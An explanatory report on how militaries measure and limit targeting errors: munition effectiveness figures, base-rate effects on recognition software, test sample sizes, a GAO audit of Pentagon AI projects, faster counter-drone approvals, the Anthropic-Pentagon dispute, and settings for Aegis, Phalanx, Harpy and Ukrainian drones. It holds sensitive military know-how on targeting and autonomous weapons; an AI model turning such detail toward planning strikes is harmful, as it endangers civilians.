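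American weaponeers take their figures from the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals, a set of reference works and software that combine a weapon's accuracy and reliability with its warhead's effects and the target's resistance to damage. In an invented example, a bomb lands within 10 metres of a launcher 94% of the time, detonates 95% of the time, and destroys a launcher at that distance 90% of the time. Multiplying the three gives about an 80% chance of destroying the launcher. Two such bombs would raise the chance to 96% if their failures were independent, but both will miss if both crews received the same wrong coordinates.

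Analysts use similar data for the collateral damage estimate. They take the distance at which blast and fragments can injure people or damage buildings, and add a margin for how far the bomb may miss. Under the formula above, 90% of bombs fall within 1.82 times the CEP, or about 9 metres here. If fragments are dangerous out to 40 metres, an analyst who wanted to account for 90% of bombs would look for homes and clinics within about 49 metres of the aimpoint. Such an estimate can be wrong about where the bomb lands and what it does there, and a bomb's CEP is the same in a village full of lorries as in an empty valley.

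### Why recognition rates depend on the setting

Software that recognises targets introduces another way to fail. It may mistake a bus for a military vehicle, and the munition may then strike the exact centre of the bus.

Suppose a search area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The recognition software detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. It will flag 19 of the 20 military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones, so about half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

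A briefing officer could truthfully describe the same software as 98% accurate, because it classifies about 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would also be 98% accurate, since 980 of the vehicles are civilian. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the correct classifications are of civilian vehicles.

Now suppose that the munition searches an area behind the front from which most civilians have fled, and that half the vehicles are military. The software and its error rates are the same, but the results are very different:

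| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

Statisticians call the proportion of real targets in the population the base rate. Before the search, the odds that a given vehicle is military are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 95/2, or 47.5. The odds that a flagged vehicle is military are therefore 47.5 to 49, slightly worse than even. Engineers can supply the 47.5, but only the intelligence staff can supply the 1 to 49, and they may have little more than an impression of how much traffic the roads carry. For 19 of this software's flags in 20 to be right, two vehicles in seven would have to be military.

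The problem is worse when a munition attacks the first vehicle it flags as a launcher and the enemy has already left. With no launchers in the search area, every flag is false. If 50 civilian vehicles drive through and each has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, the munition has a 64% chance of attacking one of them. The commander who approves the launch is therefore relying heavily on the report that launchers are there, even though that report would not usually be considered weapon performance data.

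Engineers can trade missed targets against false ones by changing the score at which the software flags a vehicle. At a stricter setting, it might detect 80% of military vehicles and wrongly flag only 0.2% of the rest. Among the original 1,000 vehicles, it would then find 16 military ones and wrongly flag about two others, so 89% of its flags would be right. It would miss three more military vehicles than before but wrongly flag about 18 fewer others. That would usually be worthwhile near a town, but a commander whose troops are under rocket fire may disagree. Choosing the right setting is partly a judgement about proportionality, which an engineer at a test range can't make in advance.

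The 2% figure may change with the setting, because it is an average over the civilian vehicles the testers used. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of cars and 11% of heavy lorries, and one test vehicle in ten was a lorry. The average is then 2%. Near a port, half the civilian vehicles might be lorries, which would raise the average to 6%. If 20 in every 1,000 vehicles there were military, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

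Procedures can compensate for some of this. A unit might launch only after a radar or a patrol has detected rockets leaving the area within the past few minutes, which raises the base rate. It might also require a second sensor to agree. If that sensor had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, requiring agreement would raise the share of correct flags from 49% to about 98%. But two cameras that respond to the same outline will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would add very little.

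### How many trials a claim needs

Error rates come from trials, and a small number of trials supports only a weak claim. Suppose a weapon fails once in every hundred uses on average. It has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent trials without failure. Testers who observe 300 straight successes can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. After only 20 trials without failure, the rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough estimate of this upper limit when there are no failures. If one failure occurs, testers need about 470 trials in total to support the same 1% claim.

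Armed forces can rarely fire an expensive munition 300 times. They can test its recognition software far more cheaply on recorded images, so they can collect much larger samples. If the software wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the true error rate could still plausibly be between about 1.2% and 3.1%. In the search area with 20 military vehicles, the share of flags that are correct could therefore be between roughly 38% and 62%.

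The total may also hide how little the testers know about the cases that matter most. If six of the 1,000 vehicles were ambulances and the software did not flag any of them, it might still flag up to 39% of ambulances. To show that it flags fewer than one ambulance in a hundred, testers would need about 300 of them, in various colours and seen from various angles.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Three hundred images of one truck, taken on one sunny afternoon, are closer to a single trial than to 300. Suppose testers make ten flights and record thirty passes on each. Passes on the same flight tend to succeed or fail together because they share the same light and ground. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between them, the 300 passes carry about as much information as 31 independent ones. If no pass fails, testers can then bound the failure rate at roughly 9%, instead of the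 1% that 300 independent passes would support. They would learn more from thirty flights of ten passes each, in different weather, but range time is expensive and schedules seldom allow it.

Stricter requirements quickly become impractical. For 19 flags in 20 to be correct when 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1% without losing detections. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to run the system on about 3,000 independent civilian vehicles without a wrong flag. Simulation can supply some of the missing data if somebody has checked the simulator against real trials, but it will leave out anything its builders overlooked. Commanders are therefore likely to work with error rates that are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

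### When test results go out of date

A bomb's accuracy changes little between countries unless somebody jams its guidance, but the error rates of recognition software can change abruptly when the place where it is used doesn't resemble the examples it learned from. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a missile using a sensor at an oblique angle. When it had to find several missiles using a different sensor almost directly overhead, the program was right only about a quarter of the time. Its confidence scores stayed high, so a commander who saw only those scores would have had no warning of the errors.

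The US Army tries to prevent this by widening the range of examples. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes software trained on imagery of relevant targets from several environments, so that it can find hidden or camouflaged ones in poor conditions. Engineers have adapted it with an operational unit, using soldiers' feedback, and plan a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. That feedback can show whether the tool is useful and which targets it misses, but it is less likely to reveal false positives, because soldiers on an exercise may never encounter the civilian traffic that would cause them. Yuma is also a desert, so a good result there would not show how well the software performs in a forest or a city.

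Deception differs from a change of terrain because an adversary looks for the conditions in which the software fails. Crews can cover a launcher with a net, weld a frame to it to alter its outline, or put out inflatable copies. A decoy that attracts a munition wastes it, and the strike may also kill people if the crew has parked the decoy beside an inhabited building. Testers can try the tricks they know of, but their 300 trials sampled past conditions, and the statistical bound does not hold once an enemy chooses the conditions. Error rates measured before a campaign are probably most reliable in its first days.

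Software updates can also make old test results out of date. Engineers may retrain the program on new imagery to improve its performance on targets under camouflage nets, and in doing so make it worse at recognising fuel tankers. Strictly, the earlier trials then apply only to the old version. Repeating all of them after every update would prevent the force from responding to the enemy's tricks in time, so testers usually repeat a selection and judge how much of the old evidence still applies. A commander needs to know the software version and the date as well as the error rate, and may have reason to set a smaller search area if the software was updated the night before.

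Some of these problems begin with the supplier. In a review of how US agencies buy AI, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data and that performance may degrade over time. Someone has to keep measuring performance after the weapon enters service, and units have to act on the results. The US Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, although testers had already seen it misclassify aircraft.

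### What auditors found in ten Pentagon projects

Outsiders seldom learn how the Pentagon tests and monitors this kind of software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress published on 14 October 2026, gives a partial view. It examines whether the department has carried out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum divided that policy into six tenets, and a 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort to implement them.

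The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the report, names the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Several of the projects concern targeting directly. AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper summary, lists sensors that would detect and track enemy drones from the Army's planned XM30 infantry vehicle, and automatic target recognition for uncrewed vessels. It also mentions a network of AI agents that the Marine Corps is testing to help battalions and small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters.

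Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and four said they had not. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, while three did not know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. All ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to.

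The figure on monitoring is the most relevant to commanders. If nobody records how often a system is wrong in the field, commanders have only the results from before deployment, which go out of date in the ways described above. The figure on risks is harder to interpret, because an office that has identified risks may have a worse system than one that has found none, or may have tested more thoroughly. The second explanation is at least as plausible, and a documented fault is more useful to a commander than a form that lists no risks.

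Error rates may not reach a unit, for reasons that two services gave in written responses. The Air Force told the auditors that it lacked transparency into the data, algorithms or characteristics of industry partners' proprietary models. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much of the work on targeting takes place.

The survey did not measure any system's accuracy, and officials answered for their own projects. EconoTimes gives its dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025, although the project summaries run to March 2026. It covered ten projects, while the department had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and officials thought the real total was higher. GAO cautions that its findings do not generalise to the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. She also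 said that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction, though people involved in building these tools understood them to be important. Her remarks appear in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the NPR story as republished by the Arizona station KJZZ.

The auditors also examined the Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. A working council in which the services could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The department accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. In Military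 Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that human judgement over a military AI system requires people to understand its operating boundaries through development, rigorous testing and training.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, while the auditors were finishing their report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to shorten the approval process for systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones. The trade publication ExecutiveGov lists its main provisions. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, so that operators can use a system while others finish the long-term paperwork. The services may not repeat a safety review of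 the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component or a use, officials must use its documents and test results to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat.

There is a reasonable case for these changes. Drones have repeatedly appeared over American bases, sometimes in coordinated groups, and a base commander who waits eight months for permission to use a tested jammer lacks its protection in the meantime. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told DefenseScoop that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Repeating a sound test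 for a second service adds cost and little knowledge. The task force had adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should make one service's results easier for another to use. An interim approval can improve the evidence if units record what happens and testers use the records.

The benefit depends on whether the first test resembled the second use. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits the ban on repeat safety reviews to the same system, configuration and use case. That limit is sensible, but its effect depends heavily on how officials define a use case. An interceptor that recognises drones by their shape and movement may have an excellent record at a desert range with few birds and no other aircraft. At a base beside a civilian airport,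 the hardware and mission are identical, but debris will land on a different population and the sky contains many more objects that are not hostile drones. Because hostile drones make up a smaller share of those objects, a larger share of alarms will be false even if the error rates are the same as in the first test.

The memorandum changes the incentives of the people who approve these systems. They must treat delay as an operational risk and explain any refusal in writing to the task force. If they don't answer within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's front office. Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. An official who doubts whether ten trials are enough must now defend the doubt to people whose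 job is to speed things up. That may be right when the doubt is bureaucratic habit, but it is more worrying when the doubt is statistical, because a short test will not have produced the evidence needed to justify it.

The department says the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use or authorise any compromise of public or service members' safety. A commander still needs authority to fire. But the evidence supporting the system may change, and a commander who receives a system under an interim approval should ask what the approval's conditions are and which tests remain unfinished.

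### A smaller operational test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is meant to answer such questions independently. It oversees trials in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions, and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions. He also ended the office's contractor support.

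Having fewer people at this office means that fewer people outside the services can examine a test plan and object that all the flights took place in clear weather, or that the test traffic contained no lorries. Those objections matter more for recognition software than for a bomb, because the software's error rate depends largely on the choice of test conditions. The number of trials need not fall, since the services carry out most operational trials themselves.

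### The dispute with Anthropic over reliability

Suppliers also have views on whether their products are reliable enough. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to allow every lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable.

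Pentagon officials replied that they had no wish to build weapons that operate without human involvement, and that existing law and policy already covered the matter. They objected to a company deciding which lawful operations its product may support. The department had already taken this position in its January 2026 AI strategy, under which, according to GAO, Responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny.

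On reliability alone, Anthropic has the stronger argument for now. A recognition program in a munition sorts images into a few classes, and testers can at least count its mistakes. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input and can fail in ways that nobody thought to test, so 300 trials without a failure cover a much smaller part of what it might do. Anthropic also knows its models better than any customer can, and the Air Force's complaint about opaque proprietary models suggests that customers know this. But the company has no special knowledge of weapons, and a judgement about models in general does not settle whether a particular model, confined to a particular task in an empty stretch of sea, would be good enough.

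The Pentagon's argument about authority is stronger. If a vendor may withdraw its product from a lawful mission, a commander faces another risk, and armed forces ordinarily decide for themselves whether a weapon has passed its tests. The argument would be more convincing if the department had published such tests for frontier models or if its test office were growing. Neither side appears to have released an error rate for a frontier model controlling a weapon. The lawsuit is unlikely to produce one because it concerns the supply chain label, which judges can rule on without knowing how often Claude would misidentify a target.

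## How limits are set before an autonomous weapon is launched

For more than forty years, armed forces have used weapons that can complete an attack on their own, mostly without machine learning. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx, Harpy-class loitering munitions, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot as weapons that can select and engage targets "under defined conditions". Commanders define many of those conditions before launch. Their methods come largely from air defence, where attacks often arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

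### Hold, tight and free

The broadest limit in air defence is the weapons control status, an order on how certain crews must be about a target before they fire. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the service's manual for air and missile defence, the area air defence commander or a delegated subordinate declares one of three statuses for a particular area and time:

- Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or on the orders of a proper higher authority.
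- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets that someone has identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
- Under weapons free, they may fire at anything that nobody has positively identified as friendly.

A change from weapons tight to weapons free makes an unidentified aircraft a permitted target. Even under weapons tight, that aircraft's protection depends on the criteria for "hostile". The Army's examples include beginning an attack, but also failing to return the right friendly identification code, which might happen to a pilot with a broken transponder.

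Commanders can set different statuses for different weapons, blocks of airspace or types of aircraft. A commander might leave crews free to shoot at ballistic missiles, because little else flies like them, but have them hold fire against helicopters. When crews cannot identify an aircraft from its own characteristics, they rely on procedures that separate airspace users by place, altitude, heading and time. Under these procedures, an aircraft in the wrong corridor looks suspicious even if its pilot has only lost their way.

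If a battery loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing and follows the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons control status and earlier directives. The Army calls this "autonomous operations", where "autonomous" describes the people rather than the weapon. The last status may be out of date. For example, headquarters may have since changed it from free to tight because friendly aircraft are returning, and the battery would not know.

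Several orders can stop an engagement, with different effects on missiles already in flight. On "hold fire", the emergency order, crews stop firing and, if the technology allows, prevent missiles in flight from hitting. On "cease fire", crews stop the firing sequence against a target but let missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold" prevents a Patriot or THAAD battery in automatic mode from engaging a specified target, and also lets missiles in flight continue. "Hold fire" is therefore the correct order, rather than "cease fire", when an officer realises that a track is an airliner.

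The power to set these limits can be delegated far down the chain of command. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the area air defence commander should delegate air defence authorities to the lowest practical level, and the commander specifies conditions and limits that depend on the threat and the complexity of engagements. A service component normally runs short-range systems such as Phalanx, so the commander of a single air base may hold the authority to use them.

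### Aegis ships and Phalanx guns

A weapons control status is an order to people, which the crew of an Aegis ship must also turn into settings. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Its crews write "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the system responds to radar tracks that meet criteria such as speed, altitude, range, heading and identity. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who watched crews train on the system, describes four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, a person engages each track directly. In two intermediate settings, the computers prepare more of the engagement, but a person still has to act before a missile is launched. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that fits the active statement unless someone intervenes. The crew has a fire inhibit switch that prevents launches.

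A hypothetical statement might direct the system to fire at any object within 20 kilometres that is flying below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and towards the ship. Airliners can cruise at about that speed, so it is mainly the altitude limit that excludes them. The captain who approves the statement is assuming that the radar will measure altitude correctly and that no friendly jet will fly low towards the ship. An object that meets all the criteria at 20 kilometres is at most 80 seconds away, which leaves little time to check either assumption. Manual control does not remove the danger. The crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* were controlling its weapons manually when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

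Phalanx leaves even less time. As the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses the result without operator input during the cycle. It uses its own radar data, such as whether an object is approaching and how fast, and does not signal aircraft to find out whether they are friendly. The crew therefore controls it mainly by deciding when to switch on automatic mode and by keeping friendly aircraft off paths that resemble an attack.

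US policy defines a human-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, according to *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cherry and Johnson, 2020). An operator at the console can order the gun to hold fire, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 3 kilometres in ten seconds. The operator can realistically intervene in time only if they notice a problem almost immediately, so the decision to switch on automatic mode matters more than the ability to stop the gun afterwards.

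### Munitions that search for a target

Unlike a defensive gun, which engages approaching targets, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for radars. Before launch, its operators define a loitering area and load a library of hostile radar signatures, but they don't need to know where the radars are. The munition flies to the area, circles, compares any emission it detects with the library, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition aborts the attack.

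Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of automation because its seeker responds to the same feature that defines the target. The munition homes on the emissions of hostile air-defence radars, which are military objectives, so the commander can check the target definition thoroughly before launch. But the signal does not show whether the enemy has moved the radar into a courtyard next to a block of flats. The abort condition doesn't protect the residents either, because it depends on whether the radar goes silent, not on who is nearby.

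Weapons that recognise images need a looser definition of the target. Rafael, an Israeli manufacturer, says its SPICE-250 guided bomb learns the appearance of a target type before a strike and compares it with images from its camera. In standard use, a pilot chooses the target type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. Rafael said in 2019 that it might later add a function that automatically selects a second target if the weapon cannot find the assigned one. It said the user's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether to allow this.

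Sari extends this to a hypothetical weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. Humans approve the target categories, how closely an object must match them, and their order of priority. The weapon finds, classifies and ranks possible targets, then tracks one until impact. The commander is approving a description of the targets that software has learned from pictures. Sari argues that nobody can complete the legal duty to verify a target when activating such a weapon.

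### Drones that keep going after the link fails

In Ukraine, most of the well-documented autonomous functions start after a person has chosen the target. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the end of an attack, so makers have added terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on course to an object that its operator has marked. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone software for navigation, target recognition and the final approach that manufacturers can build into various platforms. A commander who knows the drone model may therefore not know what it will do when the link fails.

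An attack near the border village of Borysivka, described in VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, shows the usual sequence. A reconnaissance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost them to jamming. A third crew flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with terminal guidance. The navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the warehouse, and the pilot locked on and flipped a switch. The drone dived, lost its link near the ground, and hit the outer wall. Nobody established whether the strike hurt any Russian soldiers.

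The crew had identified the building by its position, but the software was only following its image. This kind of lock contains no information about who is inside. If the Russian crew inside had left and a villager had entered, the drone would still have attacked.

The time between a human's choice to strike and the impact is often short. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a CSIS estimate that automatic target recognition in combat has an average range of one kilometre, and up to two in the best conditions. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the Hornet, a drone that Ukrainian units use against Russian supply routes, can hit a target at 200 kilometres an hour. At that speed it covers one kilometre in 18 seconds. A car may arrive or soldiers may try to surrender in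 that time, but the operator's information is still much more recent than that of a commander who has approved a forty-minute search.

A drone can also lose its lock on a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The error wasted a drone in a field, but on a street it could have hit a queue of people, and an operator without a link to the drone could not have stopped it.

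Limits on area and time matter much more if a drone can search for a target after losing contact with its operator. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert says operators guide a drone to the target's area, where it can then find and identify the target by itself. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. At the Hornet's speed, that flight would take an hour, compared with 18 seconds for the last kilometre.

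Makers must also decide what a jammed drone does when it has no target yet. A representative of the drone company KrattWorks told IEEE Spectrum (*How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*) that its drone can return home or fly through the jamming until it regains satellite navigation. A commander should know which behaviour the crew has selected, because a drone that flies on may arrive after friendly troops have taken the position.

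The table compares what commanders and crews set for each kind of weapon with what can change after they have set it.

| Weapon | Target type | Area and time | Number of attacks | What stops an attack | What can change unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis in Auto-Special | Tracks that fit speed, altitude, heading and identity criteria | Range and sector, while the statement is active | Several, up to the missiles available | The crew intervenes or inhibits firing | An airliner leaves its route, or a friendly transponder fails |
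| Phalanx in automatic mode | Fast objects closing on the ship | Close range, while automatic mode is on | Several, until ammunition runs out | The operator holds fire | A friendly aircraft or a decoy crosses the gun's field of fire |
| Harpy | Radars in the signature library | Loitering area, up to the munition's endurance | One per munition | The radar goes silent | The enemy moves the radar next to homes |
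| Munition that searches by image | Vehicle classes and a match threshold | Search area and time limit | One per munition | Time runs out, or an operator with a link calls it off | Traffic arrives, friendly troops advance, or crews surrender |
| Drone with terminal guidance | One object that the operator marks | The final approach, often under a minute | One per drone | The operator breaks off while the link lasts | The lock slips, or people approach the target |

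If each munition can attack only once, the commander limits the number of attacks by limiting the number launched. Ten munitions in the same search area could make ten attacks, and they may all make the same mistake if they share the same software.

### How procedures carry knowledge about faults

Operators see a track or a coloured box on a screen, usually with nothing to explain why it might be wrong. One person quoted by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, praised AI that picks out a target a kilometre away when the operator may not even see it. This is useful, but an operator who cannot see the target cannot check whether the box is right. Operators have to learn when to distrust the box through training and written tactics, techniques and procedures.

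Radar reflections from land, sea and rain can shorten detection range and break up tracks, according to work by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory described by CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs. A track that disappears near a coast and then reappears may look like a new object, and the display may not show that a hill caused the break. A procedure can warn the crew to expect this and tell them to get confirmation from a second source before using an automatic setting close to shore.

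Some accidents happen even though both pieces of equipment involved work as designed. In February 1991 the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse enemy radar. The gun fired at the chaff and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. Testing the gun alone might not have exposed the problem, but a written rule can prevent it by setting where ships should be, and which mode their guns should be in, before anyone releases chaff.

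Ukrainian crews have found similar weaknesses in combat. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, told Business Insider that steep dives and aggressive manoeuvres can cut the Hornet's Starlink connection, according to an August 2026 report by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. An operator watching a clear picture before the dive has no warning that it is about to disappear. A crew that knows about the fault can confirm the target and lock on earlier, and its commander can assume when planning that nobody will be able to cancel the attack during the dive.

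For warships, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for shipboard combat system manuals, requires a volume on capabilities and limitations to help crews develop their ship's doctrine. The volume must cover how those limits change in automatic and semi-automatic modes, how accurate the radar and identification data are, and what problems arise when equipment failures force one operator to search sectors that normally occupy two or more. The captain and crew then write settings for their own ship and mission.

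Service schools and doctrine centres write the more general procedures. The U.S. Army's air defence branch at the Fires Center of Excellence prepares the techniques manual *ATP 3-01.8*, and users can propose corrections to the air defence school on a standard form. When several services share procedures, their doctrine organisations sign a common text, such as the U.S. military's *Multi-service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for an Integrated Air Defense System*. If a soldier discovers a fault, someone must confirm it, agree new wording and get it into training. These steps matter because a workaround that helps one unit may endanger another, but a software update can arrive long before the manual is revised.

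In Ukraine, Zhluktenko now analyses lessons learned for the 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, turning experience into advice from inside a fighting unit. This shorter route can get advice to crews sooner, though other regiments may never receive it. Advice also goes out of date, as a rule to lock on before a steep dive could become unnecessary, or even harmful, after a change of antenna or software. Crews can judge whether a rule still holds only if it includes the reason for it and the version it applies to.

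### The same settings at sea and in a town

A search area of 25 square kilometres and a time limit of forty minutes can be cautious at sea, for example when the munition is searching for fast attack boats well away from shipping lanes. A merchant ship at 15 knots travels about 18 kilometres in forty minutes, so one that starts farther than that from the search area cannot enter it before the search ends. The commander can use radar and patrol aircraft to check the search area and an 18-kilometre belt around it. If both are clear of other vessels, that information will probably stay accurate until the search ends.

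In a town, civilians can appear in the search area soon after launch. A van can leave a garage and pass under the munition two minutes later, and a pavement can fill when a school closes. The commander's information at launch would soon be out of date, and with so much civilian traffic, a larger share of the weapon's target matches would be false. The commander would need to set a much smaller search area and a much shorter search time, or have a person watch a live feed, and in some streets no setting would be adequate.

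Surroundings also affect how safely a defensive gun can fire. Rounds that miss a missile at sea usually fall into water, but land-based versions of Phalanx fire shells that self-destruct in the air because people may be below. Friendly and civilian aircraft also need a way to avoid the gun. The U.S. Air Force describes base defence zones, which cover the reach of a base's short-range weapons and have set procedures for entry, exit and identification. Inside the United States, comparable airspace restrictions need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, which has prohibited flights over submarine bases at Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington state.

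Sari observes that automated weapons have so far mostly attacked objects such as missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Their safety record is therefore weak evidence of how safe they would be in towns. The sea can be crowded too. Fishing boats may carry no transponder, and airliners fly over narrow straits that warships use. Commanders have to judge what traffic is present and how quickly it can change.

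### How far to trust the accounts

Official manuals are the best public evidence of who may give which order. They are weaker evidence of what crews do, and the engagement settings that warships actually use are secret. The naval specification sets out what manuals must cover, but a finished manual may cover it badly. The Air Force paper on base defence is an advisory and, by its own description, not authoritative.

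Descriptions of the Harpy and SPICE-250 come largely from their manufacturers. Manufacturers are a good source on which functions a weapon has, but not on how often those functions fail. The count of more than 1,000 Bumblebee combat flights by spring 2025 also comes from the maker's documents, and it does not include a rate of wrong targets.

The best-known figure from Ukraine should also be read with care. CSIS found that terminal guidance raises drone hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, but it relied on dozens of interviews with military personnel and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. In GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed official puts the 2024 hit rate of manually controlled drones at 30–50%. Drones with terminal guidance are 3.5 to 8 times as likely to hit by the CSIS baseline, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely by the official's.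 Both baselines may be right for different units or levels of jamming. Neither source reports where the misses landed, which matters most to a commander considering a strike near a village.

It is also unclear how common these drones have become. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the total. Bondar, the analyst behind the CSIS work, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025), but this does not show how many were delivered. Trench Art, a commentary site, dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range ones to 2026, which is consistent with the planned increase but does not confirm its size.

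Footage can prove that something happened once, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it because units mostly publish their successes. An intercepted video in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reportedly shows a drone keeping its lock after losing its signal, and the Lancet footage shows a lock failing.

Claims of full autonomy are the hardest to check. After its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. One expert told UNN in 2026 that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show. CSIS, by contrast, found no systems on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently find, select and attack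 targets, although much of its evidence dates from 2024. Dnes.bg also reported in August 2026 that people largely keep control over the choice of targets. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

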